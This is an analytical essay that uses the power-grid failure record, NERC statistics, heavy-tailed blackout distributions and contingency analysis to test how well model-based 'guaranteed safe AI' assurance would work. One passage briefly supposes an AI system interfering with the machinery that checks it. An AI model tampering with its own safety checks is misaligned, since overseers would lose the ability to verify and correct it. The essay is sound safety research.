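# Whether the infrastructure failure record undermines or supports model-based safety assurance

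## What does a model-based safety guarantee promise, and how can grid failures test it?

Model-based safety assurance means arguing that a system is safe by reasoning about a mathematical model of it and its surroundings, rather than only by testing it. Structural engineers do this when they calculate the load a bridge can bear. Power grid operators do it throughout the day. Their control-room computers update a model of the network from live measurements and calculate what would happen if a line or power station went offline. Large grids rarely collapse, but when one does, investigators often trace the collapse to something missing from the model or wrong in it.

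Some AI researchers want to make advanced AI safe in a similar way, with proofs about a model of the world in which the AI acts. Power grids offer a long record of how well that kind of reasoning works in practice. Decades of mostly reliable supply could be taken as evidence that safety relative to a model is very valuable. The record could also count against model-based guarantees, because the models did not capture the rare collapses, which a guarantee against catastrophe would have to rule out. To choose between these readings, we need a fairly exact account of what such a guarantee promises and what a control room actually checks.

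### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

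The guarantee needs a world model because safety concerns outcomes. Without one, a verifier can check only relations between an AI's inputs and outputs, such as "never send this command when that sensor reads high." Those relations alone can't express a requirement like "no one gets hurt."

Under the definition, the specification should encode how much risk society accepts. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification *with respect to the world model*. The world model should include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification and, "if feasible", overapproximate them conservatively. An overapproximating model allows everything the real world could do, and possibly more. In the paper's example, the model can allow a set of human behaviours instead of predicting one, and the verifier must then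 check them all. If the real behaviour is in the set, the proof covers it. But a larger set makes the proof harder and rules out actions that would have been safe.

An appendix gives the formal version. A policy $\pi$ maps the history of observations and actions to a distribution over the next action. A world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Using a set lets the model include uncertainty that nobody knows how to express as a probability. The specification $\psi$ assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The actual world enters only through the condition that $m$ should cover all relevant effects, and the verifier cannot check that condition because it works inside $m$.

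Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough by arguing that a model can represent its own uncertainty. In their calculation, if a proof covers $n$ steps and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the specification should hold in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With half-hour steps, for example, $n$ is 17,520 in a year. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is 98.3 percent. Raising it to 99.99 percent requires an $\epsilon$ of about six in a billion. The proof does not establish $\epsilon$, which has to come from another source, such as a track record. Much of the disagreement about grids is over what their track record implies for $\epsilon$.

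Their other replies vary in strength. They point out that every safety strategy rests on some beliefs about the world, and that building a model at least puts those beliefs in writing, which is hard to dispute. They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But a plan only needs a model that is right along the path the plan takes, whereas a guarantee needs one that is right, or errs on the safe side, along every path. The paper also recommends run-time monitors and a backup system that can take over, so safety would not depend entirely on the model.

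### Why power grids entered the debate

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, also designed *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme to build such systems, funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), put balancing electricity grids first in its list of possible demonstrations, ahead of supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. The plan was for AI to help experts write a model of the grid and a specification, then train a controller and search for a proof about it. The proof would have to show that, for every starting condition in a plausible set, the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a stated figure. A simple, trusted program would check the proof before anyone switched the controller on. Human teams would audit the model, because the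 proof treats it as the ground truth.

Grids make a good test because they meet the thesis's selection criteria. A suitable domain had to be "known in principle", so that missing science or hard-to-measure quantities would not be the obstacle, and "predictable in principle", so that tiny differences at the start would not swamp the forecast. It also needed existing methods to compare against. The physics of grids is old, sensors are everywhere, and operators have run models for decades. If unmodelled conditions (states or events that a model omits or misrepresents) still cause the worst failures here, they are unlikely to be a smaller problem in domains with weaker science. Success on grids would carry over to those domains less easily, because Dalrymple picked grids for being tractable.

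The work had a financial motive as well. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion over 2022/3. Engineers also had a use for the guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, an ARIA-funded project, aimed to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. Its team says the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting such methods.

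The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that AI had advanced faster than the plan assumed, and that the programme would widen its mathematical toolkit instead of focusing narrowly on controlling physical systems. ARIA then dropped a planned second funding call for physical applications, though existing projects run to completion, and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, published a new thesis under the old title, *Safeguarded AI*, which made cybersecurity the initial focus. It keeps energy among the domains for later, as the tools mature, and still includes grid dispatch in its appendix of example applications.

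The stated reasons for this change are the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyber-defence, quicker feedback in software, and fading hopes of an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such safeguards. None of them is a finding that grids resist modelling. The change does delay a large demonstration on a working grid, which would have been the most direct evidence, so the argument has to rely more on the historical record. Ammann also observes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Those are the parts that a grid failure can test.

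### How operators check a grid

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the local networks that serve customers. Power divides among the available lines mostly according to their electrical properties rather than operators' choices, so when one line drops out, its load shifts to the others almost at once. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and protective equipment may then disconnect it, which shifts more load onto the remaining lines. A chain of failures in which each makes the next more likely is called a cascade.

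Grid operators use a set of linked calculations to guard against cascades. NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017), guidance from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, defines these calculations. A *state estimator* combines field measurements with a model of the network to calculate the size and phase angle of the voltage at every junction. A *power-flow* program uses the network model to calculate voltages and flows for any configuration an operator wants to study. *Real-time contingency analysis* starts from the estimated state and predicts the conditions that would follow each contingency under study, meaning the loss of a component. Operators must complete an assessment at least every 30 minutes, and large operators analyze thousands of contingencies every few minutes.

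The results have to satisfy the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single major component. Under the European Union's rules for grid operation, a grid is in its normal state when it is within limits and would stay within them after any contingency on the operator's list, taking into account the corrective actions available. Operators themselves set the limits for each element of the grid, covering voltage, short-circuit current, and the current a line can carry without overheating.

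The parallel with guaranteed safe AI is fairly close. The network model, including its estimated state and line ratings, corresponds to the world model, the N-1 criterion to the specification, and contingency analysis to the verifier. A pass means that, in this model, no listed loss leads to a breach.

The specification serves a broader aim. NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a binding standard, gives that aim as preventing instability, uncontrolled separation and cascading outages. Nobody checks this directly. Staying within limits after a single loss is a proxy for it, but the proxy is good only while the limits are correct.

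The comparison is weakest for the verifier. If the model is correct and the list of contingencies is finite, simulating every entry amounts to a proof about that list, but not about events outside it. European Union rules sort contingencies into ordinary ones (such as the loss of a single line or source), exceptional ones (several losses with a common cause) and out-of-range ones (several simultaneous losses without a common cause, or a loss of generation bigger than the incident that the reserves are sized for). An operator's list must include the ordinary contingencies and some of the exceptional ones, such as those that bad weather has made much more likely, but it need not include the out-of-range ones.

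One reason to limit how many simultaneous losses a safety check covers is that the number of combinations grows so quickly. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single losses, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reported solving a million double losses on the western North American grid in half a minute, using 10,240 processor cores. At that rate, all the pairs would take 25 minutes and all the triples about 58 days, during which the state of the grid would change thousands of times.

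The frequent check also typically covers where the grid would settle after a loss, not whether it would get there. Generators can fall out of step with one another before the grid reaches an otherwise acceptable state. European Union rules require a separate assessment of this dynamic stability at least once a year, and more often where stability is the tighter constraint. The same rules excuse operators from the N-1 criterion while they switch equipment or prepare a corrective action. The real-time assessment also depends on a person. *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional partners, describes it as a human judgement on the outputs of the state estimator and the contingency analysis.

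The two methods differ perhaps most in what they check. A control room checks one state of the grid for the next few minutes and gets a yes or a no. A guarantee for AI would have to cover a policy, meaning everything the system might do while deployed, and would usually attach a probability. Grid failures are therefore weak evidence about whether such proofs are possible, but stronger evidence about the step both methods share, which is trusting a result because it holds in a model.

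### A grid with three lines

Suppose three identical parallel lines carry 180 MW from a power station to a city. Each is rated for 100 MW and carries 60 MW. The contingency analysis removes one line, and the other two then carry 90 MW each. Since 90 is below 100, the check passes, and by symmetry it passes whichever line is removed.

Suppose that one line can really carry only 80 MW, for example because a joint is worn or someone entered the wrong rating in the database. The analysis uses the rating in the database, so it gives the same result as before. But if either of the two sound lines fails, the weak one has to carry 90 MW, which is more than it can. When it drops out too, the last line, rated at 100 MW, has to carry 180 MW, and the city loses power.

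The reasoning here contains no mistake, because the statement "if the ratings are right, the grid survives any single loss" is still true after the blackout. A better proof would not have helped, since a formally verified theorem about this model would have certified the same 90 MW. Years of uneventful service would not have exposed the wrong rating either. The weak line normally carries 60 MW, which is below both the true limit and the false one, so every measurement agrees with the model until a line fails.

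A model can misrepresent a condition, such as a rating, or omit an event entirely. If two of the lines hang from the same towers, one storm can take out both and leave 180 MW on the third. The N-1 check doesn't simulate that double outage unless someone has listed it.

A conservative overapproximation can account for the bad rating. The operator treats every line as an 80 MW line, whatever rating the database lists, and limits the total so that any two lines can carry it. This lowers the safe maximum by a fifth, from 200 MW to 160 MW, but the grid can now survive any single loss even with one weak line in it. The protection holds only if the rating error is no larger than the operator allowed for. If the worn joint fails at 75 MW and the total is 160 MW, losing one of the other lines puts 80 MW on the weak line, and it fails too. The margin also does not address the risk from the shared towers.

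### Two readings of the record

On the favourable reading, the best argument for model-based assurance is that grids work fairly well even though their safety checks are loose. Control rooms check a list of events rather than every possible one, work from a single best estimate where a set of possibilities would be safer, and leave the final judgement to people under pressure. If such rough checks can keep supply running for years between serious failures, a method that repairs each weakness should do better. On this view, a blackout shows engineers where a model needs extending, and they then extend it. Dalrymple (2025) argued along these lines in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, a few weeks after the April 2025 power failure in Spain and Portugal. Cautious operating margins had served grids well for decades, Dalrymple wrote, but growing complexity now strains them, and AI controllers with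 mathematical guarantees could relieve the strain. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument about bridges, reporting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, against fewer than 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had better theory. Materials and inspection also improved over that period, so better theory does not explain the whole decline, but the trend is consistent with the argument.

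On the unfavourable reading, success on ordinary days is evidence only about the ordinary conditions that engineers had in mind when they built the model, whereas a guarantee against catastrophe has to hold in unusual conditions too. In the article on blackouts, Dalrymple promises safety "under all possible operating conditions", but the next sentence limits the promise to settings "consistent with the mathematical model". "All possible" can therefore only mean all the conditions that the model counts as possible. If the worst failures come mainly from outside that set, more rigorous proof will not prevent them. After a grid failure, operators restore the supply and investigators find what the model left out. But the disasters at issue in the proposal include human extinction and permanent loss of control, after which nobody could correct the model.

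Both readings are consistent with grids usually working and sometimes failing, so deciding between them requires more specific findings.

| Question | Would support the favourable reading | Would support the unfavourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| How large are the rare failures? | Very large collapses are so infrequent that they add little to the total harm | The distribution has a heavy tail: a few enormous events carry much of the total |
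| What keeps grids running? | Reliability suffers when operators lose their models or work without them | Spare capacity, reserves and automatic disconnection do most of the work, whatever the model predicts |
| What went wrong in the major failures? | Nobody ran the check, or operators did not act on its result | The check passed, and the model behind it was wrong or incomplete |
| How good are calculated failure probabilities? | Failures occur about as often as engineers calculated | Failures occur far more often, and through routes that the calculation omitted |

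Some failures are hard to classify as evidence for or against model-based assurance. Suppose a blackout begins while the contingency analysis is out of service. This fits the favourable reading, since no model gave a false assurance. But any model depends on people and computers to keep it running, and a guarantee that lapses whenever they fail is weaker than it looks on paper. Whether such a case counts against model-based assurance depends on whether the guarantee was supposed to cover the checking machinery too. For an AI system that could interfere with that machinery, the guarantee would have to cover it.

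## How reliable have grids been, and how rare are their worst failures?

North American grid operators very rarely have to disconnect customers because of a power shortage. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports how many hours operators deliberately did so during the highest level of energy emergency. There were 0.4 such hours in 2024 and none in 2023. The highest total in the five years covered was 71 hours in 2021, or 0.8 percent of that year. Customers went without 1,015.5 gigawatt-hours during those cuts, about 0.02 percent of the grid's energy for 2021.

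The year 2021 accounts for 91 percent of the energy that customers lost to emergency cuts between 2021 and 2024. NERC's table also lists 828.1 gigawatt-hours for 2020, but that looks like an error. Spread over the 22 hours of cuts listed for 2020, it would mean that operators had disconnected about 38,000 MW on average. That would be one of the largest blackouts in the continent's history, but NERC's list of the worst days from 2020 to 2024 includes nothing comparable for that year.

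NERC scores each day with a severity risk index that combines losses of generation, transmission and customer demand. Days that score below 5 generally have little impact on the grid. Only five of the 1,827 days from 2020 to 2024 scored above 5. The worst, during the extreme cold of 15 February 2021, scored 26.09, and the fifth-worst scored 5.16. The average daily score moved between 1.29 and 1.47 with no clear trend.

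### Recent trends

NERC's *2025 SOR Infographic* (2025), a short summary of the same report, describes a transmission system that is becoming more reliable, with less severe outages and faster restoration. The supporting figures are encouraging but limited. NERC compared large weather-related transmission events, meaning those with at least 20 automatic outages of lines or transformers, in 2019–2023 with those in 2020–2024. The average time to restore 95 percent of the outages fell from 9 days to 7 after hurricanes, and from 7.6 days to 6.8 after tornadoes. It rose slightly after thunderstorms and didn't change after winter storms.

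The two periods share four of their five years, so the comparison effectively swaps 2019 for 2024. One well-handled hurricane season could produce most of the improvement. In 2024, Hurricane Helene caused 431 transmission outages, more than any other event since the analysis begins in 2015. The previous record was 352. Nearly 50,000 people helped restore 95 percent of the outages in about seven and a half days. That impressive recovery is evidence of good repair work more than of good prediction.

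NERC's *2026 State of Reliability*, published in June 2026, again found that the grid had performed reliably in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. Conventional power stations did better than before in the hardest winter week but were less available over the whole year. Their forced outage rate, roughly the share of capacity that breakdowns put out of use, reached 9.2 percent. The trade publication Utility Dive quotes NERC as saying that this rate had rarely exceeded 8 percent in the past.

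Coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a second turbine, account for most of the rise. The energy they could not have supplied grew by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal and 19.1 for combined-cycle gas. Most large coal units are over 40 years old, and many owners now start and stop them in ways their designers did not intend. Qualitrol's *Reliable Is Not the Same as Resilient*, a blog post from a company that sells grid-monitoring equipment, says the extra outages were spread over much of the year. If so, one bad storm is less likely to explain the rise. Each broken plant also leaves operators with less in reserve when something else fails.

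Performance in extreme cold, by contrast, seems to have improved. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports on a review of that winter by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Better preparation and transfers of power between regions helped operators avoid planned blackouts. The industry had been acting on lessons from winter storms in 2021 and 2022, which produced the four worst days on NERC's index. The favourable reading relies on this kind of learning from failure, although much of the work in this case consisted of protecting equipment from the cold.

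A newer problem arose in February 2025, when a transmission line fault led data centres in the eastern grid to drop about 1,800 MW of demand. Their operators probably regarded this as their equipment working correctly, but for the grid it was an unmodelled condition, or close to one. A contingency analysis that removed the faulty line but left demand unchanged would have calculated the wrong flows and voltages. The American Public Power Association reports that Jack Norris, who manages performance analysis at NERC, said such events show a growing need for accurate models of demand.

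NERC's chief executive, James Robb, told a US House committee in March 2026 that many operating measures show strong trends, but that the risk of long and serious disruptions keeps rising (Robb 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). His main worry was that demand is growing faster than supply.

### What the measures leave out

The figure for emergency disconnections includes only cuts that operators ordered, so it could stay at zero even after a cascade, in which customers lose supply without such an order. NERC separately counts severe events that weather did not cause. It lists two between 2020 and 2024, so few that a trend would be very hard to see.

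Most everyday power cuts are also missing, because they begin in local networks rather than on the transmission grid. In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) estimated that the events in NERC's disturbance records from 1984 to 2006 account for only 0.05 of the roughly 1.2 or 1.3 interruptions the average US customer had each year, or about 4 percent. A neighbourhood outage is therefore usually no evidence about whether contingency analysis works, and a household's years of good service are little evidence that it does.

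The measures also don't show how close the grid came to failing, or whether its models contain errors like the wrong rating in the three-line example. Occasionally, a rare hazard tests the grid. In May 2024, eruptions from the sun disturbed the Earth's magnetic field in the largest geomagnetic storm in over two decades, which drove unwanted currents through North American transformers. Operators had early warning and followed prepared procedures, and the grid stayed stable. This was a real test, but NERC points out that past storms have been much larger, including the one that blacked out Québec in 1989.

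### Large blackouts from 1984 to 2006

Hines and colleagues looked for trends in 933 reports that power companies had filed with NERC over 23 years. They merged reports about the same event and removed voluntary reductions and events of unknown size, which left 547 blackouts. Because companies reported small events inconsistently, the researchers concentrated on losses of at least 300 MW or 50,000 customers. When a report gave only one measure, they estimated the other at 300 customers per megawatt.

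They then rescaled each blackout to the electricity demand of the year 2000, so a loss of 300 MW counts as 498 MW if it happened in 1984 and 279 MW if it happened in 2006. The adjustment stops a growing grid from looking less reliable just because it serves more people. It also raises more old blackouts above the 300 MW threshold and drops some recent ones below it, which makes a decline in blackouts easier to find.

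Hines and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that large blackouts had become less frequent. The median year from 1984 to 1995 had 11 blackouts of at least 300 MW, and the median year from 1996 to 2006 had 17. Excluding blackouts caused by hurricanes, ice storms and other extreme natural events, the medians were 9 and 13. The number of blackouts tended to rise over time at every size threshold they tried. Even so, they did not conclude that large blackouts had become more common, partly because companies may have become better at reporting them.

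The data are missing nearly all of 1998, so the trend tests exclude that year. Reporting to NERC was largely voluntary until 2007, though the US Department of Energy required reports throughout. Incomplete reporting in the early years would make the grid look more reliable than it was then, which could hide a later improvement. Hines and colleagues think missing reports are less likely for the largest blackouts, because such public events would be hard for a company to leave unreported.

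Large blackouts did not become rarer over those 23 years, even though control rooms gained far better computers and measurements. This is a problem for a simple version of the view that the record supports model-based safety assurance. The likeliest defence is that operators used the improvement to carry more power over the same lines. Hines and colleagues mention a related conjecture, that companies were running lines closer to their limits, but found it hard to support from the data. If that defence is right, better models might have kept reliability from getting worse, though the record can't show this. The gain would also have gone into cheaper or more plentiful electricity, with no visible reduction in large failures.

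Blackouts were also 3.9 times as frequent between 3 and 7 p.m. as between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. Storms, which are more common in the afternoon, explain some of the difference. Heavier loading may explain the rest, in which case an annual average understates the risk when the grid is near its limits.

Storms, seven of them hurricanes, caused ten of the 15 largest blackouts in the data. Cascades played a part in the other five, which account for 54 percent of the megawatts lost across all 15. This is mainly because of the August 2003 blackout in the eastern United States and Canada, which interrupted 57,669 MW. The next largest interrupted 19,400 MW. Storm damage provides little evidence about a grid model, because nobody expected the model to prevent it. Cascades matter more for the argument about model-based assurance because contingency analysis is meant to prevent them. Their share of all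 blackouts is unknown, because most reports on medium-sized events do not describe what happened in enough detail.

Projecting this record forward is risky because reliability standards became mandatory in the United States in 2007, the year after the series ends, and the mix of power sources has changed greatly since. NERC's newer figures do not show whether large blackouts have become rarer, because they cover emergency cuts, transmission outages after storms, and a daily index instead. If they were joined to the older series, an apparent trend could come from the change in what NERC counts.

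### What a heavy tail means

The risk from large blackouts depends on both their frequency and their size, which varies enormously. A distribution has a heavy tail if very large events, though rare, are common enough to account for much of the total risk.

In the simplest case, the chance that a blackout exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to that size. Of 1,000 blackouts of at least 1,000 MW on a very large grid, about 900 would be smaller than 10,000 MW, 90 would be between 10,000 and 100,000 MW, and 9 would be between 100,000 and a million MW. The average size in the first band is about 2,560 MW, so its 900 blackouts together interrupt about 2.3 million MW. The second band has a tenth as many blackouts, but they are ten times as large on average, so the total is the same. The third band also has the same total, with only nine blackouts.

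In symbols, let $x_0$ be the smallest size considered and let the chance of exceeding $x$ be $x_0/x$. The probability density is then $x_0/x^2$, and the contribution of a band from $a$ to $10a$ to the expected loss is

$$\int_a^{10a} x \cdot \frac{x_0}{x^2}\,dx = x_0 \ln 10.$$

The result does not depend on $a$, so every tenfold band contributes equally to expected loss.

This is a special case of a power law, in which the chance of exceeding $x$ is $(x_0/x)^k$. Each tenfold band then contributes $10^{1-k}$ times as much to the expected loss as the band below it. If $k$ is 1.2, each band contributes 63 percent as much as the one below. If $k$ is 0.7, it contributes twice as much, and most of the expected loss comes from the largest blackouts the grid can produce. When $k$ is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average. A real grid can't lose more power than it carries, so its average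 is finite, but that average depends heavily on the size of the largest possible blackout.

If blackout sizes instead had an exponential distribution, with an average of 3,700 MW, about 964 of 1,000 blackouts of at least 1,000 MW would be smaller than 10,000 MW. These would account for 88 percent of the total loss. A blackout above 100,000 MW would essentially never happen. An engineer on such a grid would be right to concentrate on ordinary failures.

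North American blackouts look much more like the first case. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* analyzed data from 1984 to 2002, found a tail with $k$ equal to 1, and concluded that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. The arithmetic supports a slightly weaker claim. With $k$ at 1 and cost proportional to the power lost, each tenfold band of blackout sizes carries the same total risk. Large blackouts carry more only if "large" covers several bands, or if cost grows faster than the power lost.

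Hines and colleagues found no correlation between a blackout's size and its duration, which suggests that longer outages don't make cost grow faster than size. Cost might still grow faster for other reasons, such as a region-wide failure leaving no neighbouring grid able to help. Carreras, Newman and Dobson also concluded, in 2016, that large North American blackouts carry more risk than medium-sized ones. Costs vary so much that *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) proposes measuring risk on a logarithmic scale.

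How rare the worst failures appear depends heavily on the curve fitted to blackout sizes. Hines and colleagues counted 122 blackouts above 1,000 MW, or 5.3 a year, with an average size of 3,700 MW. They fitted a power law, with $k$ at about 1.2, and a Weibull distribution, a generalization of the exponential whose tail can fall off more slowly. The table shows how often a blackout as large as that of 2003 should occur under each of their fits, and under a plain exponential with the same average. The last column gives the "100-year blackout", the size that has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year.

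| Curve for blackouts above about 1,000 MW | A blackout the size of 2003 | 100-year blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, $k$ = 1.2 | Once in about 24 years | 186,000 MW |
| Weibull | Once in about 1,600 years | 33,000 MW |
| Exponential | Once in about 250 million years | 18,000 MW |

The exponential is plainly wrong, because three blackouts in 23 years exceeded its estimate for a 100-year event. A blackout of the size the power law gives would interrupt about a quarter of electricity service in the continental United States. That size is the only one of the three 100-year figures that Hines and colleagues published, and they warn that it is very sensitive to $k$. It rises to 233,000 MW if $k$ is 1.15 instead of 1.2.

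A heavy tail also makes the average of past losses a poor guide to future ones. With the power law capped at 700,000 MW, the expected size of a blackout above 1,000 MW is 4,400 MW, compared with the 3,700 MW observed. The difference comes from very large blackouts that are possible under the power law but haven't happened yet. Using the observed average to value a safety measure would therefore underrate it, by about 20 percent in Hines and colleagues' example.

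### How well does a power law fit?

For blackouts above 1,016 MW, the power law fits the data better than the Weibull, but the figures Hines and colleagues report don't support their description of it as vastly superior. In their goodness-of-fit test, a higher P value means a better match, and statisticians would normally reject a curve with a value below 0.05. The power law scores 0.76 and the Weibull 0.19, so the test does not reject the Weibull for these blackouts alone. An earlier analysis by Clauset and colleagues, which Hines and colleagues discuss, found only moderate support for a power law in blackout data.

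The exponent also depends on where the tail is taken to begin. Hines and colleagues found that $k$ was 0.90 when they fitted every blackout above 300 MW, 0.97 from 500 MW, and 1.19 from 1,016 MW. The formula for the average gives a finite answer only when $k$ is above 1, so of these three fits only the last implies a finite average. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) also finds that a naive fit to all the data puts the exponent below 1, while methods that concentrate on the tail clearly indicate a finite average. The tail methods are the better guide, since a curve fitted to hundreds of small blackouts can easily miss the few largest. The 2020 paper still warns policymakers against treating extremely large blackouts as virtually impossible. It traces the heavy tail to the sizes of cities, which is one of several competing explanations.

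*Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) fitted power laws to three measures of major failures on the continental grid. The curve described only 15 percent of events when measured by energy not supplied, under 10 percent by power lost, and 17 percent by restoration time. For power lost, that left 57 events from which to estimate the tail. "Blackouts follow a power law" is therefore a poor summary of the European record.

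A power law that fits only a small share of events can still describe the catastrophic ones. Every power law needs a lower bound, because its density would otherwise grow without limit as sizes approach zero. The events above that bound can cause a much larger share of the harm than their number suggests. In a heavy-tailed record, a tenth of the events can easily cause most of it. However, the small number of events makes the exponent uncertain, and therefore also any estimate of how often a continent-wide failure should occur.

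*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) again found heavy tails in seven years of outages across Europe, and lists earlier results for other countries. It gives exponents for the probability density, which are one higher than $k$. Converted to $k$, the European figures are 1.1 for power lost and 0.7 for energy not supplied. The earlier studies found 0.7 for power lost in Norway, and 0.6 in New Zealand and 0.8 in China for energy not supplied. In all these grids, large failures are far more common than an exponential distribution would allow. The grids differ greatly in size and design, so one country's reporting habits are unlikely to explain the pattern. The differences between the exponents still matter, because at a $k$ of 0.7 the largest blackouts dominate the expected loss, while at 1.1 each tenfold band of blackout size contributes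 about a fifth less than the band below it.

How long failures last is less settled. In the 2023 paper, a power law fitted 14 years of restoration times better than the other curves tested. The data came from the Bonneville Power Administration, a US government agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest. The longest restorations were even more common than the fitted curve implied. But for whole blackouts, Hines and colleagues found that a power law fitted durations of one hour or more very badly (P = 0.001), while a Weibull distribution fitted them well. The studies may disagree partly because they timed different things. After Hurricane Milton in 2024, crews restored 95 percent of the transmission outages in 3.9 days but needed 71.8 days to restore the last one, according to NERC. A few remote or unimportant lines can produce a very long tail of repair times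 while almost every customer already has power.

An older blackout helps to choose between the curves fitted to blackout size. In November 1965, a failure in the northeastern United States and Canada cut off about 30 million people. Hines and colleagues put it at 64,000 MW after scaling for growth in demand, slightly larger than the 2003 blackout. So two blackouts of roughly this size occurred in the 42 years from 1965 to 2006. The expected number in that time is about 1.7 under the fitted power law and about 0.03 under the fitted Weibull. Starting the count in a year known to contain a giant blackout biases the comparison towards the power law, and the grid has changed since 1965. Even with a generous allowance for both, the Weibull makes the worst failures look much too rare.

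The largest blackout in the North American record is about 64,000 MW, so the 100-year figure of 186,000 MW extends the curve to almost three times the largest observed size. North America's grid is also divided into several separately synchronised networks with limited links between them, which may stop a cascade well before it reaches that size. Past blackout sizes alone can't show whether such large blackouts are rarer than the curve implies, because that depends on the layout of the network and on how failures spread through it.

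## Are the models the reason grids are reliable?

Grid operators rely on models and grids rarely collapse, but that doesn't show that the models prevent collapses. The most direct test would compare grids that use contingency analysis with similar grids that don't. Nobody runs a large modern grid without it, so the evidence has to be indirect. There are also at least four other possible explanations for the reliability: engineers leave generous margins, operators are skilled, the industry learns from its failures, and very little goes wrong most of the time.

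### Margins and easy hours

*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) attributes the high reliability of grids in developed countries largely to the practice of estimating how much power the transmission system can carry, then designing and operating it with margins against a chosen set of likely and serious contingencies. On this account, both the model and the margin contribute to reliability. A defender of the favourable reading can reply that the margins themselves depend on the model, because an operator can't leave a fifth of a line's capacity unused without first calculating that capacity.

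The reply is only half right. In the three-line grid, an operator who limits the total to 160 MW protects the city from the wrong rating without learning of the error. That limit depends on a judgement about how wrong the database might be, which can't be derived from the database itself. Dalrymple and colleagues would write this judgement into the world model as a set of possible ratings, but somebody would still have to choose the size of the set, presumably from experience with past errors.

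Light loading is a rival explanation that the reply doesn't address. Suppose that overnight the city's demand falls from 180 MW to 75 MW. Any one of the three lines, even the weak one, could now carry all of it, so the grid would survive two line failures with the wrong rating in the database and no contingency analysis. Real grids also have spare capacity for many hours, which may partly explain the late-afternoon peak in blackouts that Hines and colleagues found. A model is tested only in the hours when operators changed something in response to a warning from the contingency analysis, and headline reliability figures don't separate those hours from the rest.

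### What operators add

Emery Roe and Paul Schulman, who study how organisations manage hazardous systems, spent several years observing the control room of the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. Their book *High Reliability Management* (2008) grew out of the electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. California had just broken up its integrated power companies and begun relying on new markets for much of the matching of supply and demand, and those markets malfunctioned badly. Even so, the operator ordered rolling blackouts on only six days in 2001, for a total of about 30 hours.

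Roe and Schulman attribute grid reliability to dispatchers, schedulers and their supervisors, whom they call reliability professionals. These professionals work between designers, who know general principles about the whole grid, and field staff, who know particular pieces of equipment. They recognise patterns across the system and turn them into scenarios for the next hour, such as what to do if a certain plant fails to start. How they work depends on how fast conditions are changing and how many options they have left.

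| | Many options | Few options |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions are stable** | "Just in case": ample reserves stand ready | "Just this way": operators impose emergency rules to calm the system |
| **Conditions are volatile** | "Just in time": operators assemble a solution at the last moment | "Just for now": quick fixes that may use up the remaining options |

Much of the skill in this account lies in making up for things the grid's and the market's designers had not foreseen. This complicates the favourable reading. If people routinely repair the gaps in formal plans, then both the plans and the people deserve credit for the record, and an automatic controller with a proof about the model would have to work without those repairs.

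But the operators' scenarios also depend on models. A dispatcher usually uses a power-flow program to find out what happens if a plant fails to start, and training simulators run on network models too. Roe and Schulman also stress that good operators avoid pushing the grid into conditions that nobody has studied. On this evidence, operators rely on calculation to establish the conditions in which their skill works well, and they use that skill to keep the grid within those conditions.

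The study covers one control room, which interested the researchers because its operators kept the grid running. It can show in detail how they did so, but not how many blackouts they prevented or whether control rooms that failed had equally skilled people.

### Airliners and the value of long service

John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, argues much more forcefully against calculation in *Rational Accidents* (2024). Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be extremely improbable, which by convention means fewer than one per billion flight hours. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to accumulate a billion hours, so manufacturers have to support the figure by calculation.

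Downer argues that calculation can't establish that level of reliability. Every test and every model depends on judgements about which differences between the laboratory and the world matter, and some of those judgements will be wrong. Even a small chance of error can use up the whole allowance. If there is one chance in a thousand that engineers have misunderstood a part, and a misunderstood part fails once in a million hours, that possibility alone contributes one failure in a billion hours, which is all that is allowed.

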